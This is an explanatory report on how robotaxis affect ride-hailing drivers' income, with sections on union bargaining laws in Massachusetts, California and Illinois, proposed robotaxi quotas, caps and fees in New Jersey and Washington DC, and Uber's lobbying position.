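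Uber told investors in August that robotaxis would probably expand the whole ride-hailing market, and Khosrowshahi believes they also bring riders to human drivers. Andrew Macdonald, Uber's chief operating officer, said in 2025 that the number of drivers could grow as more people gave up owning a car.

If robotaxis take a share *s* of trips, the market has to grow by *s*/(1 − *s*) for human drivers to keep the same number of trips. Waymo's share of the San Francisco market was about 16% in early 2026, so the market would have had to grow by about 19%. If the number of drivers also rose by 10%, the market would have had to grow by 31% in total to give each driver as many trips as before.

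Growth of 19% is possible. Waymo expanded its San Francisco service in June 2024, so the market had nearly two years to grow that much, which would take a little over 9% a year. Uber says its trips grew much faster in the American markets where its prices fell most, including San Francisco, than in the rest of the country, but it gave no figures. Official data also offer some evidence of growth, as employment at San Francisco's taxi and limousine firms rose by 7% in 2024 and total pay by 14%. However, those figures probably leave out most Uber drivers, who are self-employed, and Waymo's expansion came halfway through the year.

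Human drivers in San Francisco may have kept as many trips in total while individual drivers became less busy. Gridwise found that trips per hour fell there while drivers apparently worked longer, which fits this explanation because the same trips would be spread over more hours. That would also explain how Uber can report a growing business in a city where drivers complain about waiting.

It is harder to show that robotaxis caused the growth. Uber attributed its fast growth in Los Angeles and San Francisco to lower prices, so extra rides there aren't evidence that Waymo enlarged the market. Uber also said that trips were up in Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix, but a total for its app would include Waymo trips booked through it. To support the argument, Uber would have to publish the number of trips made by human drivers alone and compare its growth with that in similar cities without robotaxis.

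Robotaxis are most likely to create new demand by lowering fares. According to S&P Global projections that Gridwise cites, a large and profitable robotaxi business would need to charge about $1 a mile, compared with about $3.25 for a human driver. At a third of the price, people would take many rides they don't take now, but they would also have a strong reason to choose the robotaxi. Drivers would benefit mainly from trips the cars couldn't make, or from people who had sold their own car and sometimes needed a ride outside the service area. Uber admits in its paper that lower operating costs have not yet made rides more affordable.

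Uber expects total demand to keep growing, but in the same paper it wrote that drivers in many cities "will face fewer, or different, trip opportunities over time". It added that AVs could mean less work for many drivers in the long run.

National forecasts suggest that drivers have some time. S&P Global expects robotaxis to make about 10% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, according to Quartz. Total trips would need to grow by only 11% by then for human drivers to make as many as they do now. S&P Global also estimates that robotaxis may not overtake human drivers nationally until about 2041. Total trips would have to double by then for drivers to keep their current number, which takes growth of just under 5% a year from 2026. In a city where robotaxis reached half of all trips by 2031, total trips would have to grow by about 15% a year.

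## How drivers and unions have responded

Drivers and unions have said a lot about robotaxis, but direct responses to Uber's April plan are hard to find. On 26 May, six weeks after the Financial Times calculated the $10 billion total, Massachusetts drivers gathered at their State House to celebrate a new union. *Uber drivers in Massachusetts just pulled off the biggest labor win* (Willingham, 2026) quotes three drivers and a union spokesperson, none of whom mentioned Uber's spending. The spokesperson, Julie Blust, talked about self-driving cars in California, where she said drivers' pay was falling. Waymo's cars are already on the streets there, while most of Uber's are still on order.

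Uber has opposed some of its rivals' robotaxi launches. Manny Pastreich, president of 32BJ SEIU, an East Coast service workers' union that helped set up the Massachusetts union, told the Financial Times that "we'll take it" but that he wouldn't depend on it. *Uber Is Suddenly Sticking up for Workers’ Rights Now Robotaxis Are Here* (Sheera, 2026) repeats the remark.

### What drivers complain about

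Drivers in Massachusetts talk more about pay and losing their accounts than about robotaxis, which can't yet operate there without a person inside. California has thousands of union supporters and far more robotaxis, but drivers there also cited low pay, petrol prices and secrecy about how the apps calculate pay as reasons for organising, according to *California rideshare drivers join counterparts in unionization push* (Buhl, 2026).

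Victoria Acosta, who drives for Uber and Lyft near Boston, told Marinelli (2026) that a 30-minute, 20-mile trip now pays her $18. "That's not fair," she said in *Massachusetts Rideshare Drivers Rally for First-Ever Union Contract*, because none of it covers her car's depreciation. A 2024 legal settlement guarantees Massachusetts Uber and Lyft drivers at least $32.50 an hour, but only while they are heading to a pick-up or carrying a passenger. Acosta's trip is above that minimum, which comes to $16.25 for half an hour. But if she then drives home empty for half an hour, she has made $18 in an hour, before fuel.

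Many drivers are more worried about deactivation, when an app locks them out. "I live with stress — always scared to lose my app," Jean Fredo, who has driven for Uber for over seven years, said at the May rally. Mike Vartabedian, the union's principal officer, said one app had shut out drivers who shared a name with someone else. Some drivers told the union they had failed the app's photo check after shaving, according to *Rideshare drivers plan rally amid Uber, Lyft contract talks* (Solis, 2026).

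Drivers who borrowed money for a car still have to make the loan payments, whether they lose work to deactivation or to a robotaxi. Ehab Hilali, who helped to organise a second rally in November, said people bought new cars and moved to big cities only "to be let go without any warning". *Uber and Lyft drivers rallied at Bayside lot for first union contract* (Forry, 2026) lists limits on driverless taxis among the union's demands at that rally, after pay, openness about how the apps make decisions, and deactivation.

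Blust also brought up safety. That month, Waymo's cars drove into floodwater at least twice, and the company recalled its software and suspended service in six cities, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*. It also stopped taking passengers on highways while it worked on how its cars handle construction zones. Human drivers keep some trips because of problems like these, but only until developers fix them.

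### Atlanta's drivers and their missing data

Drivers in Atlanta blame robotaxis for lower pay, longer waits and fewer fares, which the Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union says its members have reported since Waymo arrived in June 2025. Liza Ramsey, a union representative, asked the city council to charge a fee on robotaxi rides to fund help for displaced drivers. The union also wants limits on the number of robotaxis, more public data about them, and a ban on robotaxi pick-ups at the airport, which is a reliable source of work for drivers.

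Ramsey told Axios that the union had no combined figures showing that incomes had fallen. Instead, members share stories and screenshots of their earnings in a WhatsApp group. This is weak evidence, since drivers have more reason to post a bad week than an ordinary one. The earnings trackers Gridwise and Solo found no general fall in Atlanta drivers' pay in 2025.

The drivers may still be right about their own earnings. Waymo's cars had driven more than 5.4 million miles in Atlanta without a human driver by the end of March 2026. If each ride took ten miles of driving, half of them without a passenger, that would be about 540,000 rides. Waymo serves only part of the Atlanta area, so a driver who works mainly in that part could lose many trips even if the citywide average changed little.

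The union could start to test this with its members' trip records, but it would also need records from drivers who hadn't complained.

### Stop, slow, share or bargain

The Teamsters, whose members include truck and delivery drivers, hold a position close to stopping robotaxis. The union has campaigned in several states for laws requiring a trained person in every autonomous vehicle. Such laws would still allow self-driving technology but remove most of the saving on labour. California's legislature passed a version for heavy trucks in 2023 and again in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both.

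Slowing the spread of robotaxis has wider support among groups that represent Uber drivers. Pastreich welcomes opposition to new launches, even when it comes from Uber. The Massachusetts union and the Atlanta group both want limits. Slower growth would give drivers time to pay off a car or find other work, and fewer people would start driving in the meantime.

Atlanta's proposed fee is meant to share the gains from robotaxis with drivers. Ramsey argued that companies that profit from replacing workers should help those workers find other jobs. The Atlanta group accepts that robotaxis are coming but also demands limits on them.

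The App Drivers Union, the new Massachusetts union, has taken the approach of **bargaining over the change**. It has the backing of 32BJ and the Machinists, a North American union that also organises drivers. Blust said drivers now had an official organisation and could "speak with one voice". When Illinois legislators passed a similar bill, the Machinists' president, Brian Bryant, said drivers could use it to negotiate for "dignity and economic security", according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *In the final hours of 2026 Illinois legislative session history made* (2026).

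Some independent groups and campaigners distrust the companies too much to expect a partnership. In an article about Chicago drivers who began organising in 2017, The Nation (2025) described Uber and Lyft as relying on drivers only until self-driving cars could replace them.

In Britain, Andy Prendergast, a national secretary of the GMB union, said in 2025 that the social effects of driverless taxis, including unemployment, needed full consideration before the public could use them. Uber formally recognised the GMB in 2021, after the Supreme Court ruled that Uber's drivers were "workers", a status between employee and self-employed. The union has little lost work to negotiate over so far, because Uber and Wayve started in London with only 15 cars.

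### How self-employed drivers can bargain

The National Labor Relations Act has given American employees a federal right to unionise since 1935, but Mondaq's *Massachusetts rideshare drivers sign up for unionization* explains that the act excludes independent contractors. Uber's drivers can form a group and call it a union, as Atlanta's have, but Uber has no duty to negotiate with it.

Competition law is a second obstacle because it treats each driver as a separate business, and businesses that agree on prices can be guilty of price-fixing. Seattle gave drivers bargaining rights in 2015, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that the city's law did not protect them from a competition claim, partly because the state government did not supervise the bargaining.

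Massachusetts, California and Illinois have since passed laws designed to avoid both problems. Each law creates a bargaining right separate from the federal one. Massachusetts and Illinois also declare that they are replacing competition with regulation, and a state official must approve any deal before it takes effect. A Massachusetts agreement is therefore formally a set of recommendations to the state's labour secretary.

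The new laws cover the whole industry. A conventional American union usually has to win one workplace at a time, which would be impractical for people who work alone in their cars. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says only one in seven organising campaigns under the federal law produces a first contract within a year.

The model depends on drivers remaining contractors under federal law. The same think tank notes in *New Illinois Law Continues Momentum for Rideshare Sectoral Bargaining* that the state laws could fail if the federal government decided that drivers were employees and the courts agreed, but it considers this unlikely.

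### From a ballot to a union in Massachusetts

Massachusetts voters approved the first of these laws, Question 3, in November 2024 with about 54% of the vote. A union first needs signatures from 5% of active drivers, which entitles it to contact details for the rest. If it reaches 25%, the state certifies it to represent every driver on the apps the law covers.

In Massachusetts, the signature threshold of a quarter of active drivers amounts to at most an eighth of the drivers who have given at least five rides in the past six months. The Legislature's *An Act Giving Transportation Network Drivers the Option to Form a Union* counts drivers as active only if they gave more rides than the median driver in that group, so at most half can qualify. If the group were 70,000 people, about 8,750 signatures would be enough.

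The Massachusetts Department of Labor Relations certified the App Drivers Union on 22 May 2026. Most sources say it represents about 70,000 drivers, though Forry reports a union figure of 100,000. Both figures count the drivers it bargains for, many of whom have never joined. According to the department's *Rideshare Driver Unionization*, drivers don't have to join or pay dues, and joining doesn't make them employees.

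Low thresholds make it easier to organise scattered, part-time workers, but they also mean the union may not know what most drivers want. The law partly makes up for this by giving a vote on any deal to drivers who completed at least 100 trips in the previous quarter, or about eight a week. Drivers who completed fewer are still bound by the result.

### California and Illinois

On 3 October 2025, Newsom signed California's law allowing gig drivers to unionize. Bloomberg Government's *California Gig Drivers Can Unionize After Newsom Signs Bill* (2025) quotes him saying it could bring up to 800,000 people into the union. He also signed a law that day reducing the insurance Uber and Lyft must carry, as part of a deal in which the companies dropped their opposition to the union bill.

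Jacobin's *The Union Deal That’s Undermining Gig Workers* (2026) reports that the California Gig Workers Union, an SEIU affiliate, has become the "union of record" for potentially 200,000 drivers. But the Center for American Progress said in August that California's drivers were still organising for certification, so "union of record" may be a step before certification.

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed the state's rideshare unionization law on 7 August 2026, and it took effect immediately, according to WVIK's *Rideshare unionization, drug-pricing oversight, plastic pellet and light pollution bills become law* (2026). It covers more than 100,000 drivers. SEIU Local 1 and the Machinists had campaigned for the law, and Uber backed it. According to TribLive, Uber had earlier promised not to fight such a bill, in a deal that also took a proposal to raise drivers' pay off the Chicago council's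 agenda.

The Massachusetts law and the Illinois General Assembly's *Transportation Network Driver Labor Relations Act* differ in ways that affect what a union can win.

| | Massachusetts | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures needed for contact details | 5% of active drivers | 10% of active drivers |
| Signatures needed for certification | 25% | 30% |
| Time before either side can ask for a mediator | 180 days | 210 days |
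| Next step if mediation fails | Drivers choose between arbitration and removing the union | Either side can ask for arbitration |
| Length of an agreement | Up to 3 years | 3 to 5 years |
| Company control of operations | Not mentioned | Protected |

Illinois also helps fund the union. Uber and Lyft must pay the state 4 cents a trip. Once a union is certified, the fee rises to 20 cents, of which 16 cents goes to the union as a grant. The union can spend the grant on negotiating and advising drivers, but not on lobbying or political donations, so it would have to use other money to campaign for a limit on robotaxis.

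### The fear of losing employee status

Some unions think these laws concede too much. AFSCME Council 31, which represents public employees in Illinois, opposed the bill because it might keep drivers from ever qualifying for full employee benefits such as health insurance, according to The Rideshare Guy.

The union has good reason to worry about the text. As long as a company complies in good faith with the new law or an approved agreement, Illinois treats it as having met its obligations to drivers under more than 30 other employment laws, including those on the minimum wage, paid leave, injury compensation and unemployment insurance. The exemption lapses after five years if the state has not approved an agreement by then.

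Drivers could still become employees if a court's final ruling classified them as employees under federal labour or tax rules, or if a company declared them employees. But a finding under Illinois's own employment laws would not remove the exemption. The Massachusetts law is more protective because no agreement there can weaken a minimum standard that would otherwise apply to drivers.

In *Two Paths for Rideshare Organizing*, Fong (2026) asks whether unions that accept such laws are legitimising Uber's business model. He describes an alternative in which governments first classify drivers as employees and unions then organise them. British Columbia passed a law classifying drivers this way in 2023. About 1,000 Uber drivers in Victoria, the provincial capital, later unionised and in spring 2026 won the first contract of its kind in North America.

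Fong cites Rideshare Drivers United, an independent Californian group that claims 20,000 members, to show what drivers lack without a minimum wage. The group estimates that drivers take home about $6.20 an hour after costs and waiting time. Supporters of the state laws can answer that Victoria's contract covers 1,000 people, while the three American laws could cover about a million.

Uber could still buy robotaxis if its drivers were employees, since employers can usually replace staff with machines. But drivers who lost their jobs could then generally claim unemployment benefit, which few can now. Under the Illinois law, an agreement between the union and the companies is supposed to address "compensation or supplemental insurance for job loss", though the two sides can agree to leave it out. If robotaxis arrive in large numbers, that clause may matter more to drivers there than any other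 part of the law.

### The first contract talks

Uber, Lyft and the App Drivers Union began negotiating in August 2026. The union sends a committee of 100 drivers, some with interpreters. By mid-November, the two sides had a tentative agreement on grievances and arbitration but disagreed about what should happen before an app deactivates a driver. Lyft said drivers should have "meaningful recourse" but the company needed to be able to act quickly on serious safety concerns.

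They had not yet discussed pay. Andy Méndez, a coordinator with the union, told Marinelli that it would present its demands the week of the November rally. "We want 80-20," he said, meaning drivers would get 80% of each fare, along with pay for time and mileage. He claimed that the companies now keep 70% to 75%. They may keep that much on some trips, but Uber's reported worldwide average is about 30%.

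How much drivers would gain may depend on how the contract treats insurance. If it subtracted insurance and incentives before dividing the fare, drivers might gain nothing, because Uber says its share in America is already below 20% by that measure. If it gave them 80% of everything the rider pays, they would get $16 of a $20 fare, compared with $14 if Uber took 30%.

The rally took place on 17 November, the day before either side could first ask the state for a mediator. *Massachusetts rideshare drivers rally for fair contract, higher wages* (Adame, 2026) reports that union leaders complained the companies lacked urgency. Its photo caption puts the crowd in the hundreds, while CBS News' *Massachusetts Uber and Lyft drivers demand better pay, protections* (2026) says thousands. Solis expected the talks to continue for at least several more weeks.

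If a mediator started on the first possible day and failed, either side could ask for arbitration from 18 December. Drivers would then vote on whether to send the dispute to an arbitrator or remove the union, which makes arbitration risky for the union. The companies could force that vote by asking for arbitration themselves. Even if the two sides settle, drivers have to approve the deal, and the labour secretary's review can take about three months. A contract is therefore unlikely to take effect before spring 2027.

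### Can a contract limit robotaxis?

Pay and deactivation are clearly within the scope of bargaining in both Massachusetts and Illinois. The number of robotaxis is much less certain.

The Massachusetts law requires companies to negotiate over "wages, benefits, and terms and conditions of work" but does not mention driverless cars. The union can ask for a limit on them, and Uber and Lyft could agree to one, but it is unclear whether the companies have to discuss it. If they refused to discuss it, the union could complain to the state's labour board.

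Both sides could draw on federal cases, though these don't bind the board. In 1964, the Supreme Court ruled that a manufacturer had to bargain before replacing its maintenance staff with a contractor's workers. In 1981, it ruled that a company didn't have to bargain over closing part of its business, only over the effects on staff. Drivers would compare robotaxis to the contractor's workers. Uber would probably say the choice of vehicles is a basic business decision, like the closure.

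Illinois law leaves much less room for that argument. It gives each company "exclusive control" over its product, prices, algorithm, operations and service areas, and no agreement can take that control away. A limit on robotaxis would almost certainly interfere with a company's operations. Requiring Uber to offer trips to drivers before its own cars would interfere with its algorithm, though this might protect drivers' income better than a higher rate per trip. Genie Kastrup, a leader of the App Drivers Union in Illinois, said the law showed that "no business model is beyond accountability", but the law excludes these parts of Uber's business from bargaining.

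A contract also wouldn't bind Waymo if Waymo ran only its own app. Both states' laws apply to companies that connect passengers with drivers, and Waymo has no drivers. If Uber and Lyft accepted a strict limit, Waymo could take the riders they couldn't serve with robotaxis, and drivers would lose the work anyway.

A union could still negotiate payments for lost work, or higher pay per trip for drivers who get fewer trips. A certified union in Illinois will also receive quarterly figures on how many rides each driver has completed. These could show whether trips fall after robotaxis arrive, and would be better evidence than the screenshots from Atlanta.

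Drivers' bargaining power will probably weaken as fleets grow. If every Uber driver in Boston logged off today, the company would have almost no other way to carry its passengers there. In a city with thousands of robotaxis, it could keep serving many of them. A three-year Massachusetts contract that began in 2027 would end in 2030, when S&P Global expects robotaxis to make about a tenth of American ride-hailing trips. The union would then negotiate the next contract from a weaker position.

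The labour secretary can also change an agreement early if market conditions change, which might include a rapid increase in robotaxis. But the secretary can change only the agreement, not Massachusetts' restriction on commercial robotaxis, which must have a person inside. The state decides whether to lift that restriction, whatever the union and Uber agree.

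## Proposed laws that would require human drivers alongside robotaxis

Unlike a union contract, a law can bind Waymo, because the company needs permission to operate and governments can attach conditions. In 2026 drivers, lawmakers and Uber itself proposed four kinds:

- **A minimum share of human-driven trips**, or quota. People must drive at least a set percentage of a company's trips.
- **A hybrid-network rule.** A company may offer robotaxis only on an app that also offers human drivers.
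- **A cap** on the number of robotaxis.
- **A robotaxi impact fee**, charged on each driverless ride or mile.

### What each rule would do to a driver's income

Suppose 20,000 drivers in a city share 1 million trips a week, or 50 each. At $14 a trip, each driver takes in $700 a week before costs. Without any rule, robotaxis would then take 300,000 of those weekly trips. The table assumes that total trips, the number of drivers and pay per trip stay the same, and that each robotaxi makes 25 trips a day.

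| Rule | Robotaxi trips a week | Trips per driver | Driver's weekly income before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300,000 | 35 | $490 |
| 85% of trips human-driven | 150,000 | 42.5 | $595 |
| Hybrid networks only | 300,000 | 35 | $490 |
| Cap of 500 robotaxis in the city | 87,500 | 45.6 | $639 |
| $1 fee that sends 5% of robotaxi riders back to drivers | 285,000 | 35.8 | $500 |

The hybrid-network rule guarantees drivers a place on the app but no trips, so it changes nothing here. In the New York simulation by Castro and his colleagues, a single company ran both kinds of car and still ended up with no drivers. Letting riders insist on a human driver would help drivers more, but only if enough riders did so and the company didn't charge much more for it.

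A quota guarantees drivers a share of the trips, but a company can still cut pay per trip or sign up more drivers to split the same work. A cap limits the number of robotaxi trips, so drivers get any growth in demand beyond that limit. A cap protects drivers less if it applies to each company separately, because every new company brings another fleet.

The Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union has asked for both a cap and a fee. Axios reports a fee of 50 cents to $1 a ride but gives no number for the cap. Even a $1 fee might not deter many riders, because at the Los Angeles prices Uber estimated, a $20 UberX trip would cost $16 by robotaxi, or $17 with the fee.

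The fee would therefore help drivers mostly through the money it raised. In the example, that is $285,000 a week, or about $14 per driver. But the union wants the money to go into a fund for displaced drivers, so someone who kept driving might get none of it. Both measures were only requests when Axios reported on them. Some of what the union wants would also need state action, and Georgia law broadly permits autonomous vehicles.

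### Uber's policy paper

Uber set out its own approach in a May 2026 policy paper. Harry Hartfield, the company's director of autonomous vehicle and AI policy, told Axios that Uber wouldn't get robotaxis into Chicago, Boston or New York without engaging on "the tough issues". Legislation had stalled in at least eight states, so the paper was partly an attempt to get robotaxi laws passed by offering worried lawmakers a slower transition.

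In the paper, Uber recommends a "phased transition to a hybrid network" but proposes no quota, cap, fee or timetable. The paper also does not explicitly call for a ban on fleets without drivers, although Uber demanded one in its lobbying.

The paper also warns that robotaxi companies may go first to cities where a minimum wage or benefits make drivers more expensive, because replacing them there saves more. Cities in Massachusetts, which has a $32.50 hourly minimum, could be among them. The logic is sound, though Uber also benefits if lawmakers hesitate to raise drivers' pay. A hybrid network wouldn't remove the incentive, since Uber would save just as much by sending its own robotaxi instead of a driver.

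### New Jersey and the 85% proposal

According to HCAMag, which summarises the Financial Times' reporting, Uber's lobbyists proposed that human drivers in New Jersey handle at least 85% of every robotaxi operator's rides during a three-year pilot. The Next Web credits Wired with obtaining the documents. Hybrid networks are meant to have ordinary drivers in their own cars work on the same app as robotaxis. Sheera mistakenly describes them as requiring people to sit inside the robotaxis.

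The rule requires human drivers to handle at least 85% of trips, or about 5.67 trips for every driverless one. A company that wanted to give 100,000 driverless rides would need about 567,000 human-driven ones.

Uber could comply easily. It doesn't publish how many trips it provides in New Jersey, but if its drivers make 1 million a week there, it could add about 176,000 driverless trips a week, enough for 1,000 robotaxis. Uber expected to have only 700 driverless cars worldwide at the end of 2026.

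Waymo has no human-driven trips, so its allowance of driverless trips would be zero. To give 100,000 driverless rides a week, which takes about 570 cars, it would also have to provide 567,000 human-driven rides. If each driver worked 20 hours a week and completed 1.5 trips an hour, Waymo would need nearly 19,000 drivers, and enough riders to keep them busy. It would in effect have to build a human-driven ride-hailing business like Uber's. Or it could put its cars on Uber or Lyft, if the law let it count those companies' human-driven trips.

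How much work such a rule preserves for human drivers depends on whether it counts vehicles or trips. If New Jersey's rule counted vehicles instead of trips, it would require 567 human-driven cars for every 100 robotaxis. But if each robotaxi does the work of four drivers, as Uber estimates, human drivers would provide only about 59% of the trips.

An 85% quota would also do little to limit the total number of robotaxis in the near term. S&P Global forecasts that robotaxis will provide only about 10% of trips nationally in 2030, so a three-year quota could easily expire before they reached 15% in New Jersey. Until then, the quota would mainly determine which companies could run robotaxis. Drivers would still benefit if it kept Waymo out, but they would lose that protection around the time they began to need it.

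The New Jersey Legislature's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate, No. 1677* (2026) would set up a three-year pilot in which a person sits at the wheel at first. The Senate's transportation committee adopted this version of the bill on 11 May, and it contains neither the quota nor a hybrid-network rule. News 12 (2026) reported that drivers would have to be at the wheel while the car operates, but a company could remove them after 50,000 miles on New Jersey's roads without a major incident that was the car's fault.

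Another clause could hurt drivers by stopping towns and cities from banning robotaxis or putting special taxes and fees on them. Newark, for example, couldn't adopt the kind of fee that Atlanta's drivers want. The bill would also require each car to have cameras and two other types of sensor. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) points out that this would effectively ban Tesla's robotaxis, which rely on cameras alone.

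Neither chamber had passed the bill as of late June, when the latest available records end. LegiScan's *NJ S1677* (2026) lists no Senate action after 11 May. An Assembly committee approved a companion bill on 1 June and sent it to the appropriations committee, which scheduled it for 23 June, according to FastDemocracy's *A 3968* (2026). The session runs through 2027, so Uber still has time to seek an amendment.

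### The Washington, DC, bill

Press accounts of Uber's position in Washington contradict each other. Gizmodo's *Uber, Fearing Getting Uber-ed, Finally Sides With Driver Unions* reports that the company "signed on to a bill that would block autonomous vehicles" there. The Next Web reports that Uber was fighting a bill that would allow them.

The Next Web is right. Washington permits only tests with an operator in the car, and the Council of the District of Columbia's *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (2026) would have legalised commercial driverless cars. Council member Charles Allen introduced it with two colleagues on 1 May. Unions opposed it too, which may explain the confusion. As introduced, it contained no quota or hybrid-network rule, but it did have a cap and a fee:

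- Each company could run up to 200 vehicles until the transport department approved its plan for parking, limiting empty driving and serving the whole city. The department would then set a new limit.
- Companies could start on-demand ride services for payment from January 2028.
- They would pay 15 cents for every mile their cars drove, with or without a passenger.
- A three-year permit would cost $6 million, including the application fee.

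At 25 trips a day each, 200 robotaxis would make 5,000 trips. JGL Law, a law firm, puts the city's ride-hailing total at roughly 95,000 to 147,000 trips a day, so one company could take about 3% to 5% of them. Five companies could take 17% to 26%, because the cap applied to each. (These shares are rough. The firm also counts fewer than 2,000 active drivers a day, which would mean more than 70 trips each.)

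The mileage charge would have cost more than Atlanta's proposed fee. If a robotaxi drove five miles with a passenger and five empty, its owner would pay $1.50. A company could pay less by keeping its cars from circling empty. Institute for Progress' *Testimony on Washington DCs Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act* recommended applying the tax to all rideshare trips, including those with human drivers. That would treat congestion from both kinds of trips the same but remove the price advantage the tax gave human drivers. The institute also wanted a cap of at least 600.

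Allen held a ten-hour hearing on 13 July. *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns* (Fischer and Reinstein, 2026) reports that support came largely from industry, business and community groups. Unions and drivers opposed the bill and raised concerns about the city's roughly 35,000 gig workers. Waymo objected mainly to the cap. It didn't seem worried about the mileage charge, according to Axios' *Waymo expects D.C. robotaxi talks to continue this summer* (2026).

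Uber argued that the bill could give Waymo a de facto monopoly, as AutoTechInsight's *Uber opposes Washington, DC, robo-taxi bill over Waymo monopoly concerns* reports. Uber wanted any law to put robotaxis and human drivers on the same app, according to Ride AI. Uber's Javi Correoso said the law should require that riders be able "to take an Uber that's driven by a human".

The $6 million permit cost gives the monopoly argument some weight. It comes to $30,000 a car for a company with 200 cars, but $300,000 a car for a startup with 20, which is several times the price of the vehicle. But the council could have fixed that by charging small fleets less, without requiring anyone to hire drivers.

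Allen published a revised bill on 10 November. Rogers (2026) reports in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* that the bill would have let both drivers and the contractors who repair robotaxis bargain collectively. It kept a limit of 200 vehicles per operator.

The transport committee still voted the bill down on 12 November (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). In October, Janeese Lewis George, a council member and then the presumptive next mayor, had called rushing legalisation "irresponsible" because of expected job losses, according to the local blog post *JLG* (Prince Of Petworth, 2026). *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (Collins, 2026) describes the outcome as both a failure and a delay. The difference is small, because the council's two-year session ends at the end of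 the year and supporters will need a new bill in 2027.

In December 2026, commercial robotaxis were still illegal in Washington, so the city had no cap or fee for them. While it lasts, the ban protects the city's drivers more than anything in Allen's bill would.

### Do mixed networks serve a city better?

Uber argues that the law should require companies to use both robotaxis and human drivers. It says cities get better service when the two work together, and that a fast rollout without drivers provokes a public backlash.

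Besides arguing that drivers can cover peaks in demand, Uber has other reasons for its claim about service. It serves 8,000 American cities where it thinks robotaxis won't work for the foreseeable future, and it complains that they have spread through wealthy parts of San Francisco but not to nearby Oakland. Some passengers also need a person's help, such as those who can't lift a folding wheelchair into the boot. And when a power cut or storm stops the robotaxis, people can still drive.

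Uber also argues that mixed networks would mean less traffic because they would need fewer empty cars. Human drivers tend to go home when there are few fares because they value their time. A robotaxi's owner has a reason to keep it on the road as long as the next fare is likely to cover its running costs, so streets could fill with empty cars.

Most of this is a good argument for having human drivers in a city, but a weaker one for requiring every robotaxi company to have them. Waymo told the Financial Times that a hybrid-network rule was unnecessary because it already operates alongside human-driven services in several cities. A San Francisco rider who wants to go somewhere Waymo doesn't serve can switch to Uber in a minute or two.

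The arrangement could break down if Waymo took so many of the easy, profitable trips that drivers quit, leaving fewer to serve places like Oakland. But Uber's own robotaxis could have the same effect if Uber sent them on the best trips and left the rest to its drivers, and a hybrid-network rule wouldn't stop that. The rule would also change nothing in the 8,000 cities where robotaxis don't work.

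Lawmakers can also address some of these problems directly. Allen's mileage charge would have made empty driving more expensive. His revised bill set a deadline for wheelchair-accessible robotaxis, but neither measure would have helped a passenger who needs someone to carry a bag to the door.

### Does a fast rollout provoke a backlash?

On Uber's August earnings call, Khosrowshahi compared robotaxis to data centres. He said some AI companies had pushed data centres through too quickly, using non-disclosure agreements, and had faced "huge public blowback". Robotaxis could face the same reaction if they passed school buses dangerously or blocked a presidential motorcade in Washington.

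Lawmakers have held up robotaxis because of concerns about jobs. HCAMag reports that bills stalled in roughly half a dozen states in 2026, largely over labour concerns. There is less evidence that the speed of the rollout was the cause. Washington rejected Allen's bill when the state had no commercial robotaxis, even though the bill limited each company's fleet and delayed paid service until 2028.

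Even if a fast rollout does cause a backlash, a hybrid-network rule is an odd way to prevent one. It wouldn't slow a company that already has drivers, so Uber could add thousands of robotaxis in a year and still comply. A cap or a phased permit would slow every company. Uber opposed a bill that had both, though it had other objections to the bill.

### Should the law require mixing?

If mixing robotaxis with human drivers makes robotaxis more profitable, companies should do it without a law requiring it. Motional and Zoox have done so in Las Vegas. But Waymo's plan to open its own app in Austin and Atlanta suggests it doesn't think reaching Uber's customers is worth giving Uber exclusive access to its cars.

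eWeek's *Uber and Waymo Push Competing Visions for Federal Robotaxi Rules* notes that requiring human drivers alongside robotaxis could limit Waymo's ability to reach riders through its own app. Uber and Lyft already have the drivers that a robotaxi company would need, so either could charge for access to them. Greg Rogers, whose think tank opposes Uber's plan, called it an attempt at "regulatory capture", meaning that a company gets the government to write rules that protect its own business. He objected that the rule would let Uber charge anyone who wanted to operate robotaxis.

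Uber can fairly reply that a company deciding whether to use drivers has no reason to consider what they would lose. Those losses are real and justify some kind of government action, but a hybrid-network rule does little to reduce them, as the example city shows. A quota or cap would preserve more work, and a fee would at least raise money for drivers who lost work.

A rule that pushed Uber's biggest rival onto an app like Uber's could easily increase Uber's share of the San Francisco market, which was already an estimated 62% in February 2026. That weakens Uber's monopoly argument too, although riders could end up paying more if one company controlled most of the robotaxis and the app. Lower permit costs for small developers would encourage competition without favouring Uber.

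### Uber's alliance with the unions

Uber previously spent years opposing laws meant to protect drivers. It repeatedly challenged Seattle's bargaining law, and it spent $59 million trying to overturn a Californian law that would have entitled drivers to a minimum wage, according to Sheera. Chief operating officer Andrew Macdonald admitted that Uber's concern for workers "might feel ironic". He wrote that its early battles with cities had "changed us" and that it had since reached dozens of agreements with labour groups.

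Sachin Kansal, Uber's chief product officer, described the strategy in more commercial terms, saying the company was "laying down the race tracks" so that it could work with many developers. A former executive told the Financial Times that "for AVs to scale, drivers have to lose." Gizmodo doubts that Uber would want protections for drivers if it had secured Waymo's cars for its own app.

Uber's proposals offer some evidence about its motives, though those motives don't determine whether the proposals are good. The rule Uber has pushed hardest would cost it almost nothing and shut out Waymo, and the quota it reportedly wanted in New Jersey would end after three years. Neither would restrict Uber's own robotaxis soon, but drivers could still benefit from either, especially where the alternative is a large Waymo fleet.

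Pastreich, the 32BJ SEIU president who said he wouldn't depend on Uber, seems to see the arrangement similarly. He told the Financial Times that pressure from Uber and labour had helped delay the next stages of the rollout, but said Uber was acting "for their own strategic reason".

He has good reason to be careful, because Uber can support a quota only while it has many drivers and few robotaxis. In the New Jersey example, Uber would reach the limit at about 1,000 robotaxis. To keep each additional one fully busy, it would need nearly 1,000 more human-driven trips a week. Uber has already committed to buying at least 35,000 cars from Lucid.

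## Other work and transition money for drivers

A quota or a cap can delay the loss of trips, but drivers who still lose them will need other income. In its policy paper, Uber wrote that robotaxis may create jobs in fleet management, maintenance, remote operations and oversight, but that these are "unlikely to absorb the majority of affected drivers". Uber did not say how many jobs there would be or what they would pay.

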